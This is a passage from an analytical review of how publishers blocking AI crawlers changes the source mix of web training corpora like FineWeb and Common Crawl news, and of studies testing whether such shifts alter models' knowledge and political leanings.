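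If that guess is right, the formula overestimates the change. If left, right and neutral outlets made up 18.9%, 19.3% and 61.8% of the rated text in 2020, the blocking rates for rated outlets would have raised the combined left and right share from 38.2% to about 56%. The observed share was 47.2%, which is about half the predicted increase. A reader who uses the Twitter-scale figures will therefore conclude that blocking explains nearly the whole change, while one who uses the news figures will conclude that the blocks removed much less text than expected.

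The discussion's percentages don't fit either set. If left and right had each grown by at least 43.5%, their combined share would have risen from 27.7% to nearly 40%. The different periods might explain this, since "before 2023" could average many crawls while 2020 may be a single one. But if both groups grew that much while balanced domains shrank by 11.3%, the hyperpartisan share before 2023 must have been between 17% and 21%, and 27.7% in 2020 would be far above the average for its period. The share would then vary so much from crawl to crawl that a difference of 3.3 points between two crawls would mean very little.

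These rises are also too large for blocking to explain at the reported rates. If one group loses 7% of its text and the other loses 18.5%, the first group's share can grow by at most 14%, whatever the starting mix (0.93 ÷ 0.815 = 1.14). A rise of 44% or 55% would be possible only if the sites that block were much larger than average, or if the rise had another cause.

A corrected version could settle this, but there doesn't seem to be a later or published version. As of December 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had posted only one version, dated 10 October 2025. The abstract gives the blocking rates but none of the composition figures.

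The fall in high-factual sources is the most usable of the disputed figures, because its denominator is reasonably clear and its size is plausible. With 55.4% of such outlets blocking, the formula predicts that their share would drop from 0.46% to between 0.21% and 0.23%, depending on how much the rest of the web blocks. The observed share fell slightly less, to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that both portions exceeded 170 billion tokens, which fits January 2020 (176.4 billion) and January 2025 (203.5 billion) in Hugging Face's list of crawls. On those totals, the amount of text from high-factual outlets also fell by about a third, from about 810 million tokens to 530 million. However, the comparison covers only two crawls out of more than a hundred, and the outlets' ratings come from MBFC alone.

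### How to repeat the count

Anyone with enough computing power can redo this measurement, because each FineWeb document comes with its web address, crawl date and number of tokens. The researcher matches each address to a rated domain and adds up the tokens for each group in each crawl. The results should include the number of tokens from each group, from all rated domains and from the whole crawl, as well as the number of domains found. Readers can then calculate a group's share of the tokens from rated domains or of the whole crawl, and they will know what 19.3% is a percentage of.

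Counting every crawl from 2020 onwards would take more work than counting two, but it would show how much the shares vary in ordinary months. FineWeb's crawls can differ a good deal in size even when they are close together. The December 2024 crawl has 131.2 billion tokens, and the January 2025 crawl has 203.5 billion. The researcher should use one version of the corpus throughout, because Hugging Face has repaired older portions after release. The January 2025 version added about 400 billion tokens to nine crawls from 2024, after the company found documents it had failed to process. That version also removed certain domains in response to a legal demand, so a publisher can be absent from FineWeb even if it never blocked CCBot.

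Common Crawl's separate news archive, CC-News, which finds articles through publishers' feeds and news sitemaps, offers a finer timeline. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) extracted the text of 1.36 billion CC-News articles dated August 2016 to April 2026. The monthly count peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and began to drop noticeably around mid-2023, about when publishers started adding CCBot to their blocklists.

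Lazzaroni and colleagues stop short of attributing the drop in volume to blocking, since they didn't compare each site's rules with its article counts. They warn that publishers that block may be underrepresented since late 2023. The drop in volume alone doesn't show which publishers left, but the archive records the source and date of every article, so a researcher could add reliability ratings and track each group's share by month. If blocking drives the change, the share from outlets rated high for factual reporting should start to fall in the second half of 2023, and each blocking outlet's articles should stop soon after it starts blocking.

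### What the text from hyperpartisan domains contains

The hyperpartisan label reflects who shares a site and appears to cover many universities and churches, so text from hyperpartisan domains can increase without an increase in partisan text.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti randomly sampled sentences from FineWeb's June 2025 portion, taking five million from each of three groups of domains: hyperpartisan left, hyperpartisan right and balanced. They counted how often each pair of words appeared in the same sentence, then used a chi-square test to find pairs that were unusually common in hyperpartisan text. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if the groups did not differ.

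Besides the university and church vocabulary, the left-leaning list includes "Climate" with "Change", "Women" with "Abortion" and "Indigenous" with "Communities". The right-leaning list includes "President" with both "Trump" and "Biden", "Pro" with "Life", and "Supreme" with "Court". These pairs reflect topics, and a neutral report on a Supreme Court ruling would also contain "Supreme" with "Court". The lists show which topics left- and right-leaning sites write about more often than balanced sites do, but are only weak evidence of the views those sites express.

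A second list gives the words that accompany terms for particular groups of people, and here there are some signs of different framing:

| Term | Hyperpartisan left | Hyperpartisan right |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | Republicans, Border, Detention | Illegal, Border, Trump |
| Transgender | People, LGBTQ, Rights | Children, Women, School |
| Muslim | Hindu, United, Americans | Islamic, World, Brotherhood |
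| Young | People, Women, Black | God, Church, Men |
| Old | Black, Scholar, Jewish | Testament, God, Biden |

"Immigrant" with "Illegal" and "Transgender" with "Rights" look like expected political language. "Old" with "Testament" is the name of part of the Bible and doesn't reflect attitudes to old people. Some pairs may come from a handful of large sites. "AFA" with "Family", another pair on the right-leaning list, is probably the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group whose pages would repeat its name often. Limiting the number of sentences from any one domain would show which pairs are widespread.

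The analysis also covers only one crawl. It describes the kind of language that becomes relatively more common if hyperpartisan domains make up a larger share of the data, but it doesn't show that these pairs have become more common in FineWeb. Running the same test on a 2020 portion would show whether they have.

Judging each document separately gives a much lower estimate of the amount of political text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had language models label random samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting nonpolitical documents as neutral. On average, 5.4% of the documents in four corpora used for initial training leaned left or right. In RefinedWeb, the closest of the four to FineWeb, 3.1% leaned left and 1.4% leaned right.

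In a check against human judgments of news articles, the labeling method missed about 40% of the left-leaning ones, so the true total is probably somewhat higher. Even so, at least nine documents in ten seem to have no clear political slant. Ceron and colleagues also found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled, whereas the news figures in the FineWeb study put the hyperpartisan right slightly ahead of the left. These results are compatible because Ceron and colleagues counted documents by content, while the FineWeb study counted tokens by source. Content is the better measure for predicting what a model will learn, but nobody has yet compared it across FineWeb's crawls from before and after the blocks.

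### Educational text has not declined

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether blocking had lowered the general quality of web text. They took 10,000 random snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015 and graded them with FineWeb-Edu's scoring model. On average, 8.3% of tokens were in snippets that scored at least 3, the cut-off for FineWeb-Edu, before 2022, and 9.7% have been since.

So there is no sign of decay, but the later period starts more than a year and a half before OpenAI's announcement, so its average includes many crawls from before many publishers began blocking AI crawlers. A rise in 2022 could hide a dip after 2023.

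The formula gives no strong reason to expect a decline in education's share. Among the million most visited sites, 9.0% of education sites block GPTBot, slightly below the overall rate of 10.6%, so blocking at these rates would leave education's share almost unchanged. However, over 20% of older FineWeb-Edu text comes from sites that now refuse CCBot, which suggests a decline. If 20% of high-scoring text disappeared and only 10% of the rest did, the educational share would fall from 8.3% to about 7.4%. The share rose instead, so something other than blocking must have changed the mix of text in FineWeb by more than a percentage point.

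The test is also a poor check on what happened to journalism. The grading model scores text for its usefulness in teaching, not for its accuracy. High-factual outlets supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020, so even if all their articles had scored at least 3 and then vanished, the educational share would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

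## Separating the effect of opt-outs from other changes

The sources in a web corpus change even when no publisher edits its robots.txt file. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two crawls of South Slavic websites made two years apart. Only about 20% of the texts in the older crawl appear in the newer one, and far too few sites block crawlers to explain that difference.

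Turnover does no harm to a comparison if the pages that leave resemble the pages that arrive. It misleads when it favours one kind of site, as several ordinary changes could:

| Change between two crawls | Likely effect on careful outlets' share of the text |
|---|---|
| The crawler gives more room to well-linked sites | Raises it, which hides losses from blocking |
| The corpus builder filters more strictly for quality | Usually raises it |
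| Local newspapers close and partisan sites open | Lowers it, which looks like blocking |
| An election dominates the news | Probably lowers their share of political text, because partisan sites write about little else |
| More outlets put up paywalls | Lowers it, which looks like blocking |
| AI-written pages multiply | Lowers their share of all text, but hardly changes their share of news |

These directions are expectations, and few of them have measurements behind them.

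### Crawling, filtering, the news and paywalls

Common Crawl's operators set a page budget for each host, a minimum score for how well other sites link to it, and rules for dropping old addresses. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work at the Common Crawl Foundation, estimate the combined effect of these settings and of the web's own turnover. In their model of the crawls from 2020 to 2025, about 40% of domains form a stable core that appears in every crawl, while the rest appear only in some. A small newspaper outside the core can therefore disappear from a release without having blocked the crawler. A higher minimum link score would remove small partisan sites as well as small newspapers, so the net effect on the news mix depends on which group has fewer links from other sites.

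Even a fixed filter removes a different share of each crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a filter requiring at least 500 characters of main text to 71 Common Crawl releases from 2019 to 2026. The share of pages that passed ranged from 54.7% to 63.1% across releases. Uncertainty about the effect of filtering is larger when comparing corpora with different filters, such as C4 and FineWeb.

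The news agenda can change within days. In a 48-hour slice of Common Crawl's news archive from mid-June 2022, Lazzaroni and colleagues counted 86,453 articles that mentioned Covid and 116 that mentioned Roe v Wade. A week later, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe. A researcher who compared word pairs from before and after the ruling would find far more text about abortion afterward, even if no publisher had changed its crawler policy.

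Paywalls are the hardest other change to separate from blocking, because publishers that sell their content tend to use both. Sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented in Common Crawl, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. But a paywall removes text only if the server withholds the full article. Even then, the archive receives a headline and a few sentences, whereas a block on CCBot prevents it from receiving any new pages.

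### AI-written pages

About a third of new web pages contain text that AI wrote or substantially edited. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 crawl. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed clear signs of AI authorship. Only 10–15% of pages carry such a date, so the figure describes dated pages, not all new ones. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites, using Internet Archive data. That study ends in mid-2025, so the exact match is partly luck, but it supports an estimate of about a third.

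The share among all pages, old and new, is much less certain. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew put it at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8% of English-only pages a month later, and at about 24% across all languages. Both teams used Pangram's open detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for AI text that detectors miss. Pew reported the share of pages it flagged, without this correction. Correcting for missed text would by itself raise Pew's 10% only to about 14%. The teams also used different detector settings. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI, while Pew's flagged about 1%. Visokay and colleagues subtract these false alarms statistically, but their more sensitive setting probably also picks up lighter AI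 editing.

AI-written text mostly reduces journalism's share of web text rather than replacing journalism. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how well other sites link to them and found that the least-linked 99% accounted for 78.8% of its growth. These are mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. In August 2026, AI-written or AI-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the best-linked group. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which about 9% showed AI use, mostly in small local papers.

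Dilution by AI text could explain some of the fall in highly rated outlets' share of FineWeb, from 0.46% to 0.26%. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 16% of English-only pages contained AI text in January 2025. If all those pages were additions to the web and FineWeb's filters kept them, the outlets' share would have dropped to 0.39%, about a third of the observed fall. With Pew's lower figures, around 5%, it would have dropped only to 0.44%. Dilution can't explain why the number of tokens from these outlets also fell. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by measuring the highly rated outlets' share of text from all rated news outlets instead of the whole corpus.

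Blocking also distorts the estimates of how much web text is AI-written. Visokay and colleagues note that their sample leaves out sites that block crawlers. If blocks had removed a tenth of all human-written pages from the sample and no AI-written ones, the true AI share would be about 22% rather than the estimated 24%.

Their method for breaking down the growth would be useful for studying opt-outs too. If a group of sites has a share *w* of the pages, and a proportion *p* of its pages contains AI text, its contribution to the total is *w* × *p*. The change in that contribution splits exactly into two parts:

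change = (average *w* × change in *p*) + (average *p* × change in *w*)

The AI share of all pages rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026. Of this, 15.7 points came from AI text spreading within the least-linked sites, and only 1.4 from those sites making up more of the crawl. The same split could be applied to political text, with *p* as the proportion of an outlet's articles that are partisan and *w* as the outlet's share of the crawl. Blocking changes *w*, while an outlet that becomes more partisan changes *p*.

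### Removing opted-out sites from one corpus

A researcher can rule out these other causes by comparing two versions of the same corpus. Fan and colleagues did this by removing from FineWeb-Edu the sites that had opted out by January 2025, which held 8% of the tokens. Both versions use the same crawls and filters and cover the same years of news, so any difference between them must come from the removal.

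The team labelled the documents in both versions with WebOrganizer, which assigns each document a topic and a format, such as tutorial or news article. The compliant corpus had a smaller share of news articles and of science and technology documents, and a larger share of personal blogs, with little other change.

In such a comparison, a small change in a category's share can hide a large loss of text. With 8% of the text gone, the share of a category that lost nothing grows by only about 9%, so blogs that made up 10% of the original could reach at most 10.9%. A category that made up 5% of the original and lost a fifth of its text would fall only to 4.3%.

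Among the 50 sites at the top of the removal list, Fan and colleagues identified nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, with about 10 billion tokens in total, and ten news sites, including the BBC, The Guardian and The New York Times, with about 1 billion. The news figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus shrank it by a further 4% or so, about 180 billion tokens, which would mean that the average publisher on that list had more text than the average of the ten large news sites. The two counts may have different bases, so the amount of news in the corpus remains uncertain.

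This comparison probably understates the effect on political text. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that look useful for teaching, so its filter had probably discarded much of the campaign coverage, opinion and partisan commentary before Fan and colleagues began. WebOrganizer's labels also don't record slant, so politics can keep the same share of documents while its content changes, for example if a neutral report on immigration disappears and a partisan one remains. And both versions already lack the articles that CCBot could not collect after publishers blocked it.

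Repeating the removal on the full FineWeb and rating each source for reliability and slant would address the problems with the filter and the labels. Using only crawls from before August 2023 would restore most of the missing articles to the original version but exclude everything published since.

### Holding each outlet at its 2022 size

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) holds the list of outlets constant instead of the text. It uses archived robots.txt files from the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl to determine which AI companies each of 8,082 news and media sites with MBFC ratings blocked in each month up to December 2025. Each site is weighted by its estimated visits from ordinary search engines in 2022. When a site blocks a company, it leaves that company's pool, and the remaining sites' weights are scaled up to fill the gap.

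Zhou and colleagues count blocks on retrieval crawlers but not on training crawlers. A site that blocks ChatGPT-User or OAI-SearchBot leaves ChatGPT's pool, but one that blocks only GPTBot stays in it. The results therefore describe the news that chatbots may look up, not the text in training corpora. Google-Extended is a partial exception, counted for Gemini because it controls both training and grounding.

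They calculate three indices for each pool, where *w* is a site's share of the pool's total 2022 search traffic:

- Factual Index = sum of *w* × factual score, from 0 (most reliable) to 10 (least reliable)
- Slant Index = sum of *w* × slant score, from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right)
- Concentration = 10,000 × sum of *w*², which is higher when a few sites dominate

An invented pool of three sites shows how blocking moves them:

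| Site | 2022 size | Factual score | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 60 | 1 | −2 |
| Magazine | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Partisan site | 15 | 7 | +6 |

If the newspaper blocks the crawler, the Factual Index rises from 2.15 to 3.88, the Slant Index moves from −0.3 to +2.25, and concentration rises from 4,450 to 5,313. The pool becomes less reliable, further right and more concentrated, although no site has changed what it publishes.

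In the real data, the sites that blocked were mostly reliable and close to the political centre:

| Kind of site | Share of all 8,082 sites | Share of blocking sites, depending on the company |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high factual reporting | 54.5% | 85–97% |
| Least biased or left-centre | 52.3% | 75–92% |
| Newspapers | 25.6% | 47–96% |

As these sites left, the pools for ChatGPT and Perplexity shifted towards less factual and more right-leaning sources. The rightward shift was strongest for ChatGPT. Grok's pool stayed almost unchanged, and Claude's became slightly less factual from April 2025. The paper describes these trends in words and charts but doesn't give start and end values. Its Factual Index chart covers only about 2.5 to 2.9 on a ten-point scale, so no pool can have worsened by much more than 0.4 points.

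Gemini's result is puzzling because its factual and slant indices barely changed, even though more sites had blocked it by December 2025 (2,871) than ChatGPT (2,613) or Perplexity (2,331). Timing may partly explain this. Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, but Gemini enters the traffic data only in February 2024, so its data may begin after the first wave of blocks. Zhou and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the stability of Gemini's pool is weak evidence that blocking did no harm.

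A simpler explanation for Claude's stability is that only 484 sites blocked its retrieval crawlers. By May 2025, however, 42% of the reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' survey disallowed ClaudeBot, its training crawler. A pool based on training crawlers would probably have changed much more.

The same method would work for training data with two changes. A site would leave the pool when it blocked CCBot or GPTBot, and it would be weighted by its number of tokens in an older portion of FineWeb instead of its search traffic. Much of the work for GPTBot and ClaudeBot is already done, because Zhou and colleagues track both in their records.

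Fixed weights also have drawbacks, because they exclude outlets founded after 2022 and give a shrinking newspaper the same importance throughout. When a site has no surviving robots.txt file for a given month, the team carries the last known rule forward. A site that disappeared from both archives before it started blocking would therefore still count as open, which would make the drift look smaller than it was.

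### How Perplexity's choices offset part of the loss

When the pool of available sites gets worse, the sources in a chatbot's answers may not worsen as much, because the system selects among the sites it can still reach. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Perplexity by recalculating the indices, weighting each site by the estimated number of visitors Perplexity sent it instead of by its 2022 search traffic. The Factual Index worsened only modestly, and Perplexity's referrals still went to more reliable sites on average than ordinary search traffic did. Slant shifted to the right, more in line with the change in the pool. Concentration more than doubled, from about 260 to 590, far more than the change in the pool could explain.

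To measure how blocking affects the site itself, the team compared 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity at some point with 5,427 that never did. The two groups' referrals followed similar trends before the blocks. Afterwards, the blocking sites' referrals fell by 46–48% relative to the others, and three statistical methods produced nearly the same estimate. The percentages are approximate because the team added one to each visitor count before taking logarithms, which affects sites with few or no referrals.

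Zhou and colleagues then examined which of the sites still open to Perplexity gained referrals. For each site, they calculated the share of similar sites, weighted by 2022 traffic, that had blocked Perplexity. When that share rose by ten percentage points among sites of the same size, an open site's referrals rose by about 52%. The rise was 17% when similarity was based on factual ratings and 4% when it was based on slant. Gains were largest among the biggest sites and close to zero among small ones. The researchers conclude that the displaced traffic went mostly to other large outlets, and more to reliable outlets than to unreliable ones.

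The 52% is too large to be displaced traffic alone. If sites with a tenth of a group's traffic block Perplexity and lose 47% of their referrals, the group's open sites could gain only about 5% overall. The calculation gives every site equal weight, so very large percentage gains at some sites with few referrals may have raised the figure. But Perplexity was also growing quickly, and if referrals grew faster at large sites than at small ones, the method would count some of that growth as displaced traffic. The team's check, which reassigns ratings and sizes among sites at random, can't rule this out because it also breaks the link between size and growth.

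The comparison of the indices is therefore better evidence than the 52%. It suggests that source selection protected Perplexity's users from part of the loss in reliability but sent them to fewer outlets, and that it did much less about slant. A training corpus doesn't get this protection unless its builder deliberately favours some sources over others.

### Following matched sites through Common Crawl

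A more direct test would follow the same news sites through successive Common Crawl releases, before and after some of them blocked CCBot. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

The study would pair each outlet that blocked CCBot with one that stayed open and had a similar rating, size, country and number of pages in earlier releases. The effect of blocking is then the difference between two changes:

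effect = (blocking site's pages after − before) − (open site's pages after − before)

Suppose the blocking site falls from 1,000 pages per release to 50, while its partner falls from 1,000 to 800. The effect of blocking is a loss of 750 pages, because the blocking site would probably have lost the other 200 anyway. The same subtraction works for tokens or pages on a particular topic.

The replacements for the missing pages are the least predictable part. Common Crawl collects two to three billion pages per release, and when a newspaper blocks its crawler, it may use the spare capacity to collect pages from other newspapers or from other kinds of sites. If outlets that still allow crawling gain pages when similar outlets block it, the corpus may keep the same amount of news but draw it from fewer or less reliable sources. If they don't, news will make up a smaller share of the corpus.

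Much of the necessary data already exists. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Common Crawl's releases to build robots.txt histories that go back to January 2023, and these would supply the blocking dates.

Researchers should draw the sample from a list of outlets that predates the blocks, since outlets that block crawlers drop out of later crawls. In the Slovak sample, *Who sets the consent signal?* found that 46 of the 47 sites with Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file were missing from the Common Crawl list. It would also help to use only sites that appeared in almost every release before the first blocks, since other sites may come and go for reasons unrelated to blocking. Researchers should also check stored articles for signs of a new paywall, because an outlet may change its paywall and its crawler rules in the same month.

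A researcher could start sooner with the news collection that Lazzaroni and colleagues built. It covers 103,052 domains and keeps duplicates, so the researcher could also see how often a blocked outlet's stories reappear on other sites. Its main weakness is that it depends on publishers' feeds. An outlet that shuts down its feed will look much like one that has blocked CCBot, unless the researcher also checks the outlet's robots.txt file.

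## Testing whether the missing text changes what a model says

Researchers can test whether missing text matters by training two models that differ only in whether their training data included it. Fan and colleagues did this with their two versions of FineWeb-Edu, the full corpus and the compliant one, which excludes sites that opted out. They call the difference in the models' performance the data compliance gap.

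The researchers measured the gap in two ways. The exact method trains each model from scratch on its own corpus. The other method trains one model on compliant text, then finishes its training several times, each time restoring a different part of the opted-out text. This avoids repeating the compute-intensive early training, but the result is approximate because the restored text is added only at the end.

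### Little change in general knowledge

The team trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The third model's corpus also left out text from 1,158 news publishers, to imitate a future in which the whole news industry opts out. The team then ran all three models on ten standard tests of school science, common sense, reading and similar skills.

| Training corpus | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
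|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Compliant | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Compliant, news publishers also removed | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The compliant model has the higher average only because of Winogrande, a test of which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Guessing would score 50% on that test, and opt-outs are unlikely to explain the compliant model's five-point lead on it. Without Winogrande, the model trained on the full corpus leads by 0.3 points. (The third model's ten scores average 42.75, so the paper's figure of 42.6 appears to be an error.) The three models seem to have performed equally well.

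Some of these tests could hardly have shown a loss, because removing text can't lower a model's score by much if the model has learned little of what the test covers. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, the models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about the same as guessing. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, they scored about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

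### Where a gap did appear

The compliant model did worse on two parts of Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. One covers facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other uses claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both are plausible guesses. The gaps on Pinocchio were less prominent in the team's longer runs, on 1.7 trillion tokens.

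Removing the 1,158 news publishers did not lower scores on the two parts of Pinocchio where Fan and colleagues most expected a drop. The first part tests whether a model can tell apart facts from different periods, but its questions come from edits to Wikipedia articles, so a model could learn the answers without newspapers. The second uses political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Fan and colleagues think reprints and other sources filled the gap, which is consistent with the many copies of New York Times passages they found on other sites.

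The clearest result was in medicine. Using the method that needed less compute, the team restored opted-out text from one field at a time and tested the models on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research papers, and on Pinocchio's health and science questions.

| Text restored at the end | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Pinocchio health and science, 100 billion | Pinocchio health and science, 1.7 trillion |
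|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medicine | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

After the long run, restoring medical text raised the PubMedQA score from 61.4 to 63.0, while restoring text from the other fields changed it by only 0.2. After the short run, restoring medical text didn't improve the score. The benefit may appear only once a model has trained long enough to use specialised text.

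Restoring the news sites was much less likely to make a difference in this experiment than restoring the medical sites, because the news sites hold only a tenth as much text, about 1 billion of the corpus's 4.5 trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues kept those proportions, so the last 100 billion tokens of the long run would have contained only about 22 million tokens of restored news. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that news doesn't matter.

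The team also tested what the models knew about 12,800 New York Times articles, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about details in them. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, the compliant model 27.5%, and the model without news publishers 27.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that compliance leaves a model without some specific knowledge. They may well be right, but the first two scores differ by 1.4 points, which is about the standard error of each score, and guessing would get 25% right. A model that got all kinds of opted-out text back at the end of its training scored 26.9%, lower than the compliant model.

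### Noise, model size and frontier models

The paper reports one model for each corpus, so it can't show how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random start. In the restoration experiment's short training run, restoring news raised the score on Pinocchio's questions about different periods from 53.0 to 54.2, while restoring medical text raised it to 54.3. Medical articles should not help with such questions more than news does, so differences of about a point can probably arise by chance.

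The models' small size is a bigger problem. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models this small may lack the capacity to memorise much, and that larger ones memorise more and faster. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89.8% on the New York Times questions without being shown the articles. That doesn't prove it had trained on them, since a capable model can often work out a likely answer from the wording. But a small model that barely beats guessing shows little knowledge of the newspaper, so removing the articles from its training data can't lower its score much.

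A frontier model could therefore show a larger gap in details, because it can retain more of its training text, or a smaller one, because it trains on far more text and its developer may license the missing articles. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, but they do show that a university group can honour opt-outs and still train a small model that does as well on common tests as one trained without honouring them.

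None of these tests included questions about a model's political or moral opinions. The PolitiFact questions come closest, but they are about whether a claim is true. Two models can agree that a government cut benefits and disagree about whether it should have. A data compliance gap near zero therefore doesn't show that a model's views are unaffected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who measured the change in FineWeb's sources, left its effect on models' political neutrality to future research.

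### Do models' views follow their training text?

Researchers had linked training text to models' political views before opt-outs became common. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues studied how left- and right-leaning text shifts a model's behaviour and how that shift carries over into its tasks. Ceron and colleagues summarise this and similar work as showing that developers can shift a model's political leaning slightly.

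Ceron and colleagues then compared models' stances with those in the text the models had learned from. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each, and combined the results into scores from −1 (consistent opposition) to +1 (consistent support) on eight policy issues. For the training text, they had a language model judge whether sampled documents supported or opposed the same policies, and scored each corpus as:

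stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the model's scores and the data's scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' answers tended to support the same policies as their training text, such as more welfare spending and environmental protection.

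This is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the four corpora used for initial training are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. The result fits the idea that training text shapes the views a model expresses, but it can't show what would happen if one kind of source disappeared. Ceron and colleagues describe it as an association, not a causal effect.

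The similarity between the corpora matters for opt-outs because it suggests that the choices builders usually make when collecting and filtering web text don't change its broad political direction. Those choices did change how strongly the text leaned on some issues, including economic and foreign policy. However, RefinedWeb, one of the four corpora, predates the blocks, so the comparison doesn't test the removal of mainstream news.

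### How much slanted text it takes

Two experiments deliberately changed the training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained copies of it further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard follow-up training in English. Finally, they asked each copy 144 questions about China and counted how often its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra text had no effect, the rate would be about 50%.

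With 6,400 scripted articles, the rate reached almost 80%. The other two sets also raised it, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events, which suggests that the articles' wording and framing also mattered. After 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the one trained on random web pages still answered that it was.

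The 80% measures how often the answers changed, not by how much. The conditions also favoured a large effect. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when a source produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly spoken in one country. English-language partisan sites don't meet the language condition, and they are less coordinated than a state's propaganda office.

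The second experiment, reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), used matched English texts. The team took 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Other researchers have found that Grokipedia leans further right than Wikipedia. The team trained copies of two Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions, using roughly 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

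Each model then debated simulated users over five turns, and the researchers recorded how often it ended up accepting the user's argument. They assigned left- and right-wing users to both sides of every question, so a model couldn't favour one group just by agreeing with that group's usual position. The table gives the acceptance rate for left-wing users minus the rate for right-wing users, in percentage points.

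| Model | No extra training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia text erased the models' preference for left-wing users. The paper describes the smaller model's preference as reversed, but −1.2 is too close to zero to support that. Training on Wikipedia also reduced the preference, by almost six points in the larger model, so comparing the Grokipedia-trained models only with the original models would have exaggerated Grokipedia's effect. Any test of opt-outs also needs a control model trained on comparison text.

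Elbouanani and colleagues measured which users a model gives way to, not the opinions it states unprompted. Still, their experiment shows that a modest amount of English text can change a model's political behaviour. That amount is of a similar order to the drop in FineWeb, where outlets with high factual ratings supplied roughly 280 million fewer tokens in the January 2025 crawl than in the January 2020 crawl.

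In both experiments, however, the models were trained on slanted text alone after the rest of their training, whereas opt-outs only reduce the amount of one kind of source in a huge mixture. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures suggest that hyperpartisan sites' share of the rated text rises by only about three percentage points, which would leave most of the training text unchanged. The experiments show that a model's views can shift, but not that they would shift after such a small change in the mixture.

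On topics that state media cover heavily and other outlets don't, blocking could leave a model with much more one-sided text than the corpus average suggests. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while traditional producers of high-quality text are making theirs harder to reach. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that editorially controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These are shares of state-media pages, not of the whole web, and the rise began long before publishers started blocking AI crawlers.

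### How far later training overrides the web text

After the initial training on web text, developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If this later training determines the model's political behaviour, a change in the web text might not affect the answers users see.

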